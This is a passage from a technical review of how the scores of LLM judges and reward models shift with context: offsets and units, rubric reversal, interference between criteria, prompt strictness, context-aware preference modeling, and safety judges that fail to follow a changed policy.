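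This result need not contradict the essay audit, because the two studies measured different things. Sunkavalli measured the distance between a judge's scores and the human scores, and much of that distance was an offset shared by all of the judge's scores. Mukherjee and colleagues measured correlation, which doesn't change when such an offset is removed, so the correction would have shown no improvement on their measure. Conversely, rescaling may have brought the health judges' scores closer to the human ones while lowering the correlation.

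The judges also differed in how well they agreed with people before rescaling, which probably explains why rescaling did harm. When the true correlation is weak, a slope estimated from a small sample can come out negative, which reverses the judge's ranking on that criterion. By a standard approximation, with a true correlation of 0.14, this happens in over a third of samples of ten, about a fifth of samples of 40 and 4% of samples of 160. With a correlation of 0.5, as in the essay audit, it happens in about 7% of samples of ten and almost never in samples of 30. The audit's simplest correction uses only an offset, so it cannot reverse the ranking. A developer with few human ratings and a judge that correlates weakly with them would do better to correct only the offset.

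Demonstrations work differently because they can change which answers the judge prefers. A line with a positive slope only stretches or shifts the existing order within a criterion. That order was the main problem with the health judges. Fine-tuning raised the spread of their scores from 32% of the human spread to 107%, averaged over three model families, yet the correlation only rose from 0.081 to 0.129. Their unit had been wrong, and correcting it barely helped, because the scores still had little to do with the quality that the human raters had in mind. (The human ratings came from a merged pool of annotators, so the study could not measure how far the raters themselves agreed on these answers.)

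The study's other benchmark, which had three human raters per answer, shows a danger in linking judges or contexts without human data. On linguistic acceptability, five judges correlated with one another about as strongly as the human raters did (0.356 and 0.357), but judges and humans correlated at only 0.207. Anchors scored by the judges themselves could align such judges closely, but the common scale would still reflect the judges' shared preferences. On the one criterion with a checkable answer, judges and humans correlated at 0.418, not far below the 0.474 between humans. Conversion can help most there, because the judges already measure roughly the right thing.

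### Judges that rank better than they grade

Converting scores to a common scale is the obvious remedy when a judge ranks responses correctly but sets the boundaries between grades in the wrong places. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern among judges of computer-use agents, which are AI systems that operate ordinary software by clicking and typing. The benchmark has 1,019 recorded runs, which people labelled as successes or failures. People also graded the 440 successful runs on how efficient the agent was and how well its actions matched the user's intent.

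The team compared two measures for these grades. ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the judge's grades. Macro-recall is the share of runs that get exactly the right grade, averaged over the grades so that common ones don't dominate. Six of the seven judges had a higher AUC than macro-recall, including the best judge, GPT-5.5, with 66.7% and 63.5%. The exception was Gemini 3 Flash, with an AUC of 55.8% and a macro-recall of 56.0%. Sun and colleagues conclude that judges can tell the levels apart but set the thresholds badly.

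The gap between the two measures is weak evidence for that conclusion, because their baselines differ. A judge that gives every run the same grade has an AUC of 50%. Its macro-recall is 50% for intent, which has two grades in the data, and 33% for efficiency, which has three. The average is about 42%. GPT-5.5 scored 17 points above the baseline in AUC and 22 points above it in macro-recall.

The verdicts on success and failure are better evidence of misplaced thresholds. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were about equally accurate, at 87.4% and 87.7%. But GPT-5 rejected 13% of the successful runs and accepted 12% of the failed ones, while Sonnet rejected 3% and accepted 20%. Across all 27 judges, wrongly accepted runs outnumbered wrongly rejected ones by three to one. If a judge reported a confidence score instead of a verdict, a developer could use human labels to choose a stricter cut-off.

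Converting the grades for intent to a common scale would not make them useful. Judges gave the top grade almost regardless of what the agent had done, and no conversion can separate two runs with the same score. Telling such runs apart would require a finer scale or a different prompt, and even then the judges may not be able to do it.

### Correcting offsets during training

Some methods build the conversion into the reward model or the reward. Wang, Shi and colleagues, in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose Prompt Bias Calibration, which predicts each prompt's average score and subtracts it. A small extra layer reads the network's state at the end of the prompt, before the response begins, and outputs a number *C(x)*. Training adds a second term to the Bradley-Terry loss:

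$$L = -\log\sigma(r^+ - r^-) + \eta\big[(r^+ - C)^2 + (r^- - C)^2\big]$$

Here *r⁺* and *r⁻* are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, and η sets the weight of the new term. The squares are smallest when *C* is halfway between the two scores. For scores of 101 and 99, *C* should be 100, and the corrected rewards are 1 and -1. This resembles subtracting a group's mean, but it works for a single response.

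The reward model doesn't learn from the new term which prompts have better answers. Adding the same amount to *C* and to both scores leaves the loss unchanged, so the offset is still undetermined, and the subtraction removes it. Wang and colleagues assume that once the offset is gone, different kinds of prompt should have similar average rewards. When some prompts have better answers than others, the method discards that difference. Discarding it made selection worse when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted prompt averages on HelpSteer.

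Prompt Bias Calibration was prompted by reward models that attach an offset to a format. Suppose the training data contains academic papers only for prompts that ask for papers, and briefs only for prompts that ask for briefs. The preference pairs never compare the two formats, so the reward model may learn a high offset for anything that looks like a paper. During reinforcement learning, a paper would then receive a higher reward even when the user wanted a brief. In the team's example, a user asks for an advertising phrase about healthy eating. An ordinary reward model gave -3.01 to a passage written as a technology article and -3.15 to an advertisement. With Prompt Bias Calibration, the scores were -5.76 and -4.19 respectively, which puts the advertisement first.

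Subtracting *C(x)* can't have caused that reversal, because it lowers both responses' scores by the same amount. The change must come from training with the extra term, possibly because the term penalizes large gaps between the two scores. When *C* is halfway between them, the squared differences between each score and *C* add up to half the squared gap. Wang and colleagues suggest that predicting the average early also lets the network focus on what distinguishes the responses. Either way, the method addresses format bias indirectly, and the loss doesn't guarantee that papers and briefs end up on one scale.

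An earlier approach used a reference level for each prompt. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replaced the raw score with

$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the converted score is the log of the probability that the response beats one at the reference level. A score one point below the reference becomes -1.31, a score equal to it becomes -0.69, and scores two and four points above it become -0.13 and -0.02. Reaching the reference level is therefore worth much more than exceeding it by a wide margin. Because the curve flattens, the choice of reference changes how much reward each prompt still offers for improvement, which subtracting a constant does not. If the reference responses to one prompt are poor, mediocre answers to it already earn almost the maximum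 reward, so training does little to improve them.

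## How far scores move when only the context changes

Experiments can show how much a real scorer's offset and unit depend on the context. The researcher keeps the response fixed, changes something else in the judge's input, and subtracts the old score from the new one. If a score is *a + q/u*, as in the earlier model, then moving from context 1 to context 2 changes the score of a response of quality *q* by

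$$d = (a_2 - a_1) + q\left(\frac{1}{u_2} - \frac{1}{u_1}\right)$$

If only the offset differs, *d* is the same for every response. If the unit differs too, *d* rises or falls steadily with quality. When equally good responses get different values of *d*, the new context can change their order, and no choice of *a* and *u* describes the change.

Part of any difference in scores is noise, even at temperature 0, a setting meant to make a language model give the same output for the same input. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran seven judges at temperature 0. Two identical runs gave a response the same score between 64% and 98% of the time, depending on the judge and the benchmark. An experiment on context therefore needs a repeat run with the context unchanged for comparison.

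### Changing the numbers on the scale

Most rubrics use high numbers for good responses. Kim and colleagues reversed the numbers, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor, and left the descriptions of the levels as they were. They converted each reversed score *s* back to the usual direction with

$$\tilde{s} = s_{\min} + s_{\max} - s$$

which is 6 - *s* on a five-point scale. A judge that follows the descriptions should end up with the same score either way.

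In 34 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, scores given under the original and reversed rubrics agreed less often than scores from two runs of the original. The largest drop was for Gemma-4-31B on MT-bench's ten-point scale, from 95.6% agreement to 62.3%. On ratings of summaries, agreement fell from 90.1% to 65.2% for GPT-4o mini, but only from 86.2% to 81.9% for GPT-5.4.

These rates measure how often scores change but not in which direction, so they don't distinguish an offset from a change in the order of responses. One kind of offset is easy to remove, though. Suppose a judge is biased towards high numbers and adds *a* to every score. A response that should get *q* gets *q + a* under the original rubric. Under the reversed rubric, the judge writes 6 - *q* + *a*, which converts to *q - a*, so the average of the two scores is *q*. Kim and colleagues propose this averaging, which requires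 one more scoring run, but they don't assume that the two errors are always equal and opposite. Reversing the rubric doesn't reveal a bias towards the middle of the scale, and averaging doesn't remove it. A judge that writes 4 instead of 5 under the original rubric writes 2 instead of 1 under the reversed one, and the 2 also converts to 4.

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) varied the range of the scale instead. Ten models rated 501 sentences for sentiment and 521 for toxicity on scales of 1 to 7, -3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100, with three prompts of increasing detail. They converted every score to the 1-to-7 scale and measured each judge's bias as its average distance above or below the human ratings.

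With the model and prompt fixed, changing the scale moved the bias on toxicity by 0.19 points on average and by 0.93 at most (15.5% of the range). On sentiment, the average was only 0.06. Most of the shift came from the scale from -3 to 3. Without it, the average shift on toxicity was 0.07 and the largest was 0.29.

Judges using the -3 to 3 scale rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff think this is probably because judges treat 0 as "neutral" rather than as the middle of a range. If so, the size of the error depends on the sentence being rated. A judge that gives a harmless sentence 0 instead of -3 produces a converted score of 4 on the seven-point scale, which is three points too high. A vicious insult still gets 3, which converts correctly to 7. Subtracting 0.31 from both converted scores would leave the first too high and make the second too low. Prompts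 that defined each value reduced the error in the original ratings.

### Judging criteria together or one at a time

A judge with a checklist can read one criterion per call or all of them at once. Judging them together is cheaper, but it gives every criterion a new context. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* states what a judge would have to do for this not to matter. Let *J(x,R)[r]* be the verdict on criterion *r* when the judge reads conversation *x* with the list of criteria *R*. Then

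$$J(x,R)[r] = J(x,R')[r]$$

for any two lists *R* and *R′* that contain *r*. The paper calls violations of this condition rubric interference, and it tests for them in four ways:

- Expansion compares the verdict on a criterion judged alone with the verdict on it in the full list.
- Subsetting compares a short list with a longer one that includes it.
- Reordering shuffles the list.
- Noise injection adds criteria written for unrelated conversations.

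The main experiment tests expansion on HealthBench, where each medical conversation has between 2 and 32 yes-or-no criteria. The judge saw at most ten of these. Qwen3-32B, the largest of the four models tested, gave fully matching verdicts on only 36% of the conversations. Repeated runs agreed at least 98% of the time, so noise is not the main cause of the mismatches.

However, if the 98% counts single verdicts, comparing it with the 36% overstates the effect, because one changed verdict is enough to keep a whole conversation from matching. Counted individually, 88.7% of Qwen3-32B's verdicts stayed the same. With nine criteria and independent changes, that rate would leave about 34% of conversations fully matching, and a rate of 98% would leave about 83%. So roughly one verdict in nine depends on the context, which is still several times more than noise would produce.

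Longer lists do not always make this worse. On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B's agreement per verdict was 89.5% with two criteria in the list, 88.2% with four and 88.4% with eight. Most of the change came from adding the second criterion. On ResearchQA, judges grade answers to scientific questions from 0 to 4 on each criterion. There, the average change did grow, from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.34 with four and 0.36 with eight.

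Reordering the checklist changed nearly as many grades as expanding it. On ResearchQA, 74.0% of Qwen3-32B's grades stayed the same when the checklist was shuffled, 72.6% when unrelated criteria were added, and 72.0% when single judging was replaced with joint judging. The order of a checklist carries no information about the response, so none of the changes caused by shuffling can be a legitimate use of context.

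These shifts do not seem to be simple offsets, which would change every total by the same amount and keep responses in the same order. On FLASK, a benchmark of general instructions with exactly three criteria per response, Qwen3-32B's totals from single and joint judging had a correlation of 0.79. On ResearchQA, the correlation was 0.91, and a response's total differed by 2.34 points on average between the two. The higher correlation is probably due in part to the number of criteria, which ranges from one to eight per question on ResearchQA. A response with eight criteria will usually get a higher total than a response with two, however the judge reads them.

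A single FLASK case shows what a total can hide. The task was to fill in a blank about business ethics, and Qwen3-14B graded the answer from 1 to 5 on three criteria:

| Criterion | Judged alone | Judged together |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | 3 | 4 |
| Factuality | 3 | 2 |
| Readability | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 10 | 10 |

Two grades moved in opposite directions and the total stayed the same. Adding a constant to the joint grades can't restore the single ones, and a training method that weights factuality above comprehension would give the response a lower overall score.

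### Training a judge to ignore the other criteria

The same paper proposes a remedy, Self-Anchored Rubric Alignment (SARA), which uses the judge's single-criterion judgments to train its joint ones and needs no human labels. At each step the judge writes an evaluation of the full list, and a program splits the text into one analysis per criterion. A slowly updated copy of the judge then computes word probabilities for each analysis with only that criterion in its prompt. Training moves the judge's own probabilities, computed with the full list in the prompt, towards the copy's. A second term in the loss keeps the verdicts and the format from degrading. The training lists are shuffled and sometimes include criteria from other conversations.

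It helped most on graded criteria. The share of ResearchQA answers with fully matching grades rose from 22% to 59% for Qwen3-8B and from 25% to 42% for Qwen3-32B. On FLASK, the share rose from 41% to 59% for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-8B's average change per grade also stopped growing as criteria were added, staying at 0.08 points for two, four and eight criteria.

On HealthBench the gains were smaller, and Qwen3-32B stayed at 36% while its agreement per verdict fell from 88.7% to 88.1%. The method also helped Qwen3-14B much less in thinking mode, where the model reasons at length before it answers. Matching grades on ResearchQA rose from 22% to 29% in thinking mode and from 23% to 52% in ordinary mode. In thinking mode the analyses of different criteria are not clearly separated, so the program often cuts the text in the wrong places.

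A more basic doubt is whether the single-criterion verdict is the right one. The paper compared its judges with GPT-4.1 on HealthBench. Before training, Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1 on 77.3% of verdicts when it judged the criteria together and on 72.9% when it judged them singly. After training, the figures were 73.1% and 70.6%. For this model, training improved consistency by moving the joint verdicts away from those of GPT-4.1, the stronger judge. For Llama-3.1-8B, agreement in joint judging rose from 72.6% to 75.5%. The paper acknowledges that related criteria may sometimes provide useful context, which its method does not distinguish from interference.

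### Longer instructions and different rubrics

Vaugrante and Hagendorff's other task had right and wrong answers. Judges saw 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. For each question, they compared Gemini 3.1 Pro's answer with the reference answer and said whether Gemini's was correct. The prompts ranged from a minimal instruction to a long one with principles, a step-by-step procedure and more examples.

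The study defines leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepts a wrong answer. Leniency fell by 28.9 percentage points between the minimal and the long prompt, while accuracy hardly changed. The published error counts and leniency rates show how both can be true:

| Prompt | Errors in 12,000 verdicts | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
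| Minimal | 406 | about 330 | about 76 | 81.3% |
| Short, with examples | 386 | about 283 | about 103 | 73.3% |
| Long | 475 | about 249 | about 226 | 52.4% |

The long prompt made judges reject three times as many right answers. But errors are rare on this task, so the share of all answers that judges accepted fell by only about 1.9 points. Most of this looks like an offset, or equivalently a higher bar. The long prompt turned 2.5% of verdicts from "correct" to "incorrect" and 0.6% the other way. (The labels are not fully independent of the judges. Wherever at least 90% of the 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort agreed, their majority verdict counted as the truth.)

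These prompts all had the same standard of correctness, and changing the standard can have a much larger effect. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), replacing a strict safety rubric with a lenient one changed between 32% and 70.5% of verdicts, depending on the judge, and at least 99% of the changes were from unsafe to safe. A judge ought to respond to such a change, but the pass rates under the two rubrics are not comparable. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) finds that strictness depends more on a rubric's content than on its formatting, the rule for combining verdicts or the choice of judge model. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that the judge model mattered most, probably because their prompts differed in detail but not in what counted as correct.

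Rubrics can also change the outcome of a comparison. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, had five judge models choose between two answers on 619 items from two benchmarks, LLMBar and LLMEval². They used three rubrics:

- The standard rubric asks for the better or correct answer.
- The strict rubric adds that an answer with any material error should lose.
- The evidence-first rubric tells the judge to check factual support and compliance with the instructions before choosing.

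Every judge saw each pair in both orders under each rubric, which makes six conditions. The team then modelled the log-odds that judge *j* prefers answer A on item *i* under condition *c*:

$$\text{logit}(p_{ijc}) = a_j q_i + b_j + \delta_c + \kappa_{jc} + \varepsilon_{ijc}$$

Here *q* is the panel's shared preference for A, *a* is how strongly the judge responds to it, and *b* is the judge's general leaning towards A. δ is the shift that a condition causes in the whole panel, κ is the extra shift in one judge, and ε is the remainder. A shared shift reverses only close verdicts. If δ is -0.5, a judge that was 57% in favor of A drops to 45% and switches its choice, but one that was 88% in favor drops to 82% and still chooses A.

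Ba and colleagues use the shifts as a warning sign that a verdict may be wrong, and don't report how often verdicts changed under each rubric. They combine sensitivity to conditions with two measures of uncertainty into one risk score. The score separated wrong majority verdicts from right ones slightly better than the best of four simpler measures, with an AUC of 0.654 against 0.640 on LLMBar and 0.632 against 0.603 on LLMEval². Both differences are smaller than the variation between random splits of the data, so these two benchmarks provide only weak evidence that sensitivity to the rubric marks wrong verdicts.

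The design also can't detect a change in leniency, because leniency cancels when a judge chooses between two answers. Each judge's *a* is the same in every condition, so any change of unit or order that a rubric causes ends up in the remainder, mixed with noise.

Rewording a prompt without changing its standard can change how widely a judge spreads its scores. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found that Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of a pool of machine-learning research proposals the same score, although it wrote a different and relevant justification for each. Paraphrasing the prompt raised the standard deviation of its scores from 0.31 to 0.53. The same paraphrase had no effect on the previous version of the model, so a prompt that works with one version of a judge may not work with the next.

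### A scored example in the prompt

Developers sometimes show a judge an example that already has a score, to give it a sense of the scale. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) tests this on 1,753 queries from RewardBench 2. Each query comes with four candidate responses, which the judge rates separately from 1 to 10. The judge succeeds only if the correct response gets the highest score, and a tie for highest counts as a failure.

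For each query they picked another query at random, had GPT-5.4 score a response to it, and put that query, response and score into the prompt. The example was a good response, a bad one, one of each, or a response from a different category of task. GPT-5.4 then judged the four candidates:

| Example in the prompt | Accuracy with one score per response | Accuracy with the mean of eight scores |
|---|---|---|
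| None | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| Good response | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| Bad response | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| One of each | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| Different category | 72.4% | 81.7% |

With one score per response, every kind of example improved accuracy a little, and an example of a bad response helped most. These gains were about the size of the margin of error (2.1 points for the baseline) and disappeared when the judge averaged eight scores. An example from a different category helped as much as a good one from the same category, so any benefit from the examples has little to do with their subject. A single sentence naming what matters for the category, such as valid reasoning in mathematics, helped more, raising accuracy to 74.7% with one score and 83.6% with eight.

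We can learn very little about offsets from these results, because all four candidates for a query share the same example and therefore the same offset. An offset would affect accuracy only at the ends of the scale, where a 9 and a 10 can both become a 10 and tie.

The example differs between queries, so if examples shift the scores, pooling responses to different queries would mix those shifts into the comparison. Lail and Markham hoped that an example would make scores more consistent between queries, but their measure compares responses only within a query. A direct test would score the same responses once with a good example and once with a bad one, then subtract one set of scores from the other.

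Zhang and Yang come closer to that test. They gave judges a sound research proposal with a list of defects that reviewers had found in a different proposal. The sound proposal had none of these defects, but every judge still lowered its score, by 0.95 points for an older version of Qwen, 0.30 for the newer version and 0.27 for two versions of Gemma. The size of the offset therefore depends on the judge, so a correction measured on one model won't carry over to another.

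### The right order at the wrong level

Progress reward models estimate from video how much of a robot's task is complete, on a scale from 0 to 100. *ProgressCompass* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on 120 videos in which a single frame does not show how much of the task is done. In one task, the robot presses the same button eight times, and each press looks the same.

The models first received only the instruction for the whole task. They then received an instruction for the step underway, written by people who knew what had already happened. An estimate for one step also needs a starting level. In one version this was the step's true position in the task, and in the other it was the level at which the model had ended the previous step. The table gives the mean error, with the rank correlation between the estimates and time in brackets:

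| Model | Whole-task instruction | Step instruction, true start | Step instruction, model's own start |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProgressLM | 17.95 (0.74) | 4.18 (0.99) | 16.70 (0.99) |
| Robo-Dopamine | 15.59 (0.74) | 3.43 (0.98) | 4.66 (0.97) |
| RoboMeter | 25.42 (0.53) | 4.91 (0.93) | 11.39 (0.92) |
| TOPReward | 30.95 (0.56) | 6.70 (0.90) | 9.42 (0.89) |
| VLAC | 24.43 (0.72) | 4.50 (0.97) | 17.13 (0.94) |

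Telling the models which step was underway improved both the order and the level of their scores. Setting the starting level wrong then left the order almost unchanged but made the level much less accurate for some models. ProgressLM kept its rank correlation of 0.99, but its mean error rose from 4.18 to 16.70, nearly as high as without any help.

Suppose a task has four equal steps, and the model rates each finished step as only 40% complete. Each step then adds 10 points instead of 25, so the final estimate is 40. The curve rises throughout, so its rank correlation with time is perfect, but the error grows from 15 points after one step to 60 after four. Someone could still use the scores to find the most advanced moment in the video, but a monitor set to stop the robot at 90 would never stop it.

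Adding a constant can't correct that curve, because the error is different after each step. Multiplying by 2.5 corrects it only if the model's scores are too low by the same fraction every time. Robo-Dopamine lost little from chaining its estimates, which suggests that it rated finished steps as nearly complete.

### Which shifts a constant can remove

Zhang and Yang sort changes in a judge into three classes with different remedies. They studied new versions of judges rather than new contexts, but the classes apply to both. If all scores shift by the same amount, the responses keep their order and calibration works. If the order changes, no function of the old scores recovers the new ones, and the only remedy is to score the responses again. If the scores collapse onto one value, calibration cannot help, and developers should not use the judge in that setting.

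The move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 was mainly a change of origin. The newer judge was stricter by 0.73 standard deviations, and the two versions disagreed about whether a proposal passed in 33% of cases. A conversion fitted on 48 proposals cut this to 19%. The move from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 also looked like a change of origin, and a straight-line conversion fitted on 40 or more proposals typically removed over three quarters of the average gap. But even a line fitted on the whole pool explained less than 8% of how the gap varied across proposals. Part of that variation is the judges' own randomness, but the ranking of the proposals also changed more between versions than between two runs of the same version, so a conversion can correct the average and still leave many individual scores wrong.

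On this basis, the context effects above differ a good deal in how far a constant would help:

| Change of context | What a constant could do |
|---|---|
| Reversed scale | Remove a uniform pull towards high numbers |
| Scale from -3 to 3 for toxicity | Correct the average, but probably not harmless and toxic sentences alike |
| Criteria judged together | Little, since grades can move in opposite directions |
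| Longer instructions | Undo most of the added strictness, if the judge gives a score and not just a verdict |
| A different scored example for each query | Remove any offset, but only with a separate constant for each example |
| Misplaced starting level | Correct one step at a time, but not a whole video |

Scoring some of the same responses under both contexts gives the constant offset between the two sets of scores. Correcting for this offset is enough if the differences vary no more than they do between two runs under one context. If the differences change linearly with the score, the scale has changed too. If they scatter around any line by more than the noise between runs, the responses have to be scored again under one shared context.

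## When a change of context should change the score

A score that stays the same in every context can be a sign that the judge is ignoring the context. Suppose a judge rates general polish regardless of the rubric, and so gives an answer 7 under both a rubric for accuracy and a rubric for brevity. The two scores have the same offset and unit, so they are comparable, but they measure neither accuracy nor brevity.

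The two conditions that Chen and colleagues set for edits to a response also apply to changes of context. A score should stay the same when the change does not matter, as when the criteria are reordered, and should change when the standard changes. Rubric interference, in which a verdict on one criterion depends on the other criteria, violates the first condition. A judge that ignores its rubric violates the second, and ignoring the rubric improves its results on tests of stability.

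*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) tests the first condition by giving GPT-4o mini each rubric in its original form, with the criteria reversed, and with the wording changed. The paper's method, which turns the rubric into a locked specification and then adjusts the distribution of scores, was generally robust to these changes. But adjusting scores to one target distribution could also hide the effect of a much stricter rubric, so this kind of test needs to be paired with one in which the scores should change.

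In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the meaning of single criteria from HealthBench and left the conversation and response unchanged, so the verdict should have flipped every time. With Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, it flipped for 16.8% of responses written by Gemma and 32.2% of those written by Llama. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, although the team checked them by hand. The judge was also weak in general. When the team kept the criterion and swapped a response that met it for one that violated it, the verdict flipped in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. Neglect of the rubric therefore doesn't fully explain the low figures, and a stronger judge might do much better.

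Agreement between judges does not reveal this kind of fault, because judges can share it. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without human labels made judges agree more with one another, but not more with people.

### Two sources of error

Many prompts include too little context to determine which response is better. The best answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) propose first working out the context, then judging the responses within it.

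Let Δ be the true difference in value between two responses to a prompt *x*. If the missing context could be any of several possibilities *z*, with probabilities *p(z|x)*, then Δ is the average of the differences under each:

$$\Delta = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\,\Delta_z$$

A hat marks the model's estimates. Adding and subtracting the same term, then applying the triangle inequality, gives a bound on the model's error:

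$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \sum_z p(z \mid x)\,|\Delta_z - \hat\Delta_z| + \sum_z |\hat\Delta_z|\,|p(z \mid x) - \hat p(z \mid x)|$$

The first sum is the error in judging responses within each context, and the second is the error in inferring the context. Suppose that 70% of the people who ask how a vaccine works are children and 30% are doctors. A simple answer is 2 points better than a technical one for a child and 3 points worse for a doctor. The simple answer's true average advantage is 0.7 × 2 - 0.3 × 3 = 0.5 points. A model that judges both cases perfectly but estimates the share of doctors at 50% gets 0.5 × 2 - 0.5 × 3 = -0.5, so it scores the technical answer higher. Its error is 1 point, all from the second sum.

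As contexts become more detailed, the error shifts from judging the responses to inferring the context. With no added context, there is nothing to infer, so all the error comes from judging. If the context identifies the better response, judging is trivial, but inferring that context is as hard as answering the prompt. Context-aware modeling is useful between these extremes, where one piece of information, such as the user's profession, is enough to decide many comparisons.

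### Preferences that reverse

The approach works only if models use the context they receive. Most preference data cannot show whether they do, because the same response usually wins in any plausible context. Pitis and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 Turbo write over 20,000 examples in which a second context reverses the preference. In one example, the task is to write an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One completion covers nutrition and history, and the other covers economics. The first is preferred when the criterion is nutritional facts, and the second when it is the effect on the food industry. Another version of the dataset uses scenarios about the user instead of criteria.

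Every preference has a reversed counterpart, so a model that sees no context can only guess. All but one of the models in the study scored each completion on its own, and the completion with the higher score counted as the model's choice:

| Model | No context | With criterion | With scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Instruct (8B) | 49% | 85% | 75% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 52% | 93% | 81% |
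| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 90% | 75% |
| Mistral reward model (7B) | 51% | 87% | 75% |
| The same reward model after training on reversals | 51% | 99% | 96% |

People agreed with the labels in 97% of 100 sampled cases with criteria and 95% with scenarios. Without the special training, the models did worse with scenarios, probably because a scenario only implies what the user wants.

The results were much worse when the context conflicted with ordinary ideas of quality. Pitis and colleagues told the models to rate poor responses higher and tested them on human preferences from Chatbot Arena. The original Mistral reward model normally agreed with people on 78% of these pairs, so a full reversal would have lowered agreement to 22%. It fell only to 65%. Training on reversals lowered it to 52%, and GPT-4 Turbo reached 39%. The models date from 2024, but the pattern suggests that a scorer will follow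 an unusual criterion less well than its accuracy on reasonable criteria would lead us to expect.

None of these tests compares scores across contexts, because both completions in a pair are scored under the same criterion. A reward model could rank 99% of these pairs correctly and still score every essay three points higher under the economics criterion.

### What averaging over contexts assumes

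The averaging in Pitis and colleagues' bound doesn't need the offsets to match, provided the scorer rates both responses in every context and gives the contexts the same weights for both. With the earlier model of a score, *a + q/u*, the difference between the averages for responses 1 and 2 is

$$\sum_z p(z \mid x)\left[\Big(a_z + \frac{q_{z,1}}{u_z}\Big) - \Big(a_z + \frac{q_{z,2}}{u_z}\Big)\right] = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\,\frac{q_{z,1} - q_{z,2}}{u_z}$$

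The offsets cancel, but the contexts can still use different units. In the vaccine example, suppose that one point in the doctor context stands for half as much quality as one point in the child context. The doctors' gap of 3 then appears as 6, and the average becomes 0.7 × 2 - 0.3 × 6 = -0.4, so the technical answer now wins even though nobody's preferences have changed.

Such a difference in units could easily arise, because a reward model trained on human choices learns larger score gaps where annotators are more consistent. If doctors agree with one another more than children do, the doctors' context gets more influence per person. We can't tell from the scores whether it should, because that depends on the users.

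Counting choices avoids the need for a common unit. Under the Bradley-Terry model, children choose the simple answer 88% of the time and doctors 5%, so it gets 63% of all choices. Doubling the gap between the doctors' scores for the two answers only lowers this to 62%, because a minority's strong preference counts for little more than a weak one. Pitis and colleagues note that ordinary Bradley-Terry training already combines hidden contexts by the Borda rule, a voting rule that may serve some groups badly.

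The offsets matter again if the scorer rates each response only in the context it seems to suit, such as by rating the simple answer only for children and the technical one only for doctors.

### Safety judges under a changed policy

Safety policies legitimately differ between products. A journalist's writing tool may need to describe violence that a children's tutor should avoid. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 judges, including three built for safety work, adapt to such differences when classifying user requests as safe or unsafe.

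They define two properties. Let *f(x | s)* be the verdict on request *x* under policy *s*, and let *x + c* be the same request with an explanatory note *c*. Over *N* requests,

$$\text{Sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\{f(x_i + c_i \mid s) \ne f(x_i \mid s)\}$$

$$\text{Steerability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\{f(x_i \mid s') \ne f(x_i \mid s)\}$$

Sensitivity is the share of verdicts that change when the judge learns something about the request, and steerability is the share that change with the policy. Both count changes whether they are right or wrong, so the team also measured accuracy.

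The sensitivity test used 194 English requests containing slang or events from after July 2024, near many of the judges' training cutoffs. A note explaining the new term raised the judges' F1 scores by 0.06 on average. F1 combines the share of unsafe requests a judge catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Notes taken from other requests did not notably lower the scores, so the judges largely met both conditions on this test. On 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, notes about regional terms did not consistently help, probably because most judges could already interpret the terms.

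Changing the policy was far less effective. Under one variant, any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe. Under another, even neutral information about a sensitive topic was unsafe. On the multilingual requests, these variants should have changed over 15% of verdicts, but the judges changed 5% on average. Even if every change was correct, the judges missed about two thirds of the required changes. Accuracy fell by up to 0.15. Removing the original policy had almost no effect on accuracy, which suggests that the judges had been applying a similar policy of their own.

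Two further experiments indicate that the judges understood the instructions. Most correctly applied an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe, although the Claude models and the small Tiny Aya misclassified 15% to 45% of the requests that were unsafe in the ordinary sense. When the team replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with categories 1 and 2 but kept the definitions, steerability more than doubled. The judges seem to have trouble because their learned idea of safety overrides the written definition.

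The strict-to-lenient swap in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* changed a far larger share of verdicts than we see in these results. The two findings are compatible because the policies, requests and judges all differed, but together they show that a judge's response to one policy change is a poor guide to its response to another.

For a company that compares two products under two policies, low steerability is worse than an offset because it is harder to detect. The company can find an offset by having the judge score the same requests under both policies. A judge that applies its own policy to both products gives nearly identical verdicts in that test, so the pass rates appear comparable. They are, but they measure compliance with the judge's policy instead of the company's policies. Alloula and colleagues found no consistent relation between a judge's steerability and its accuracy,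 so high agreement with human labels under a standard policy doesn't rule out low steerability.

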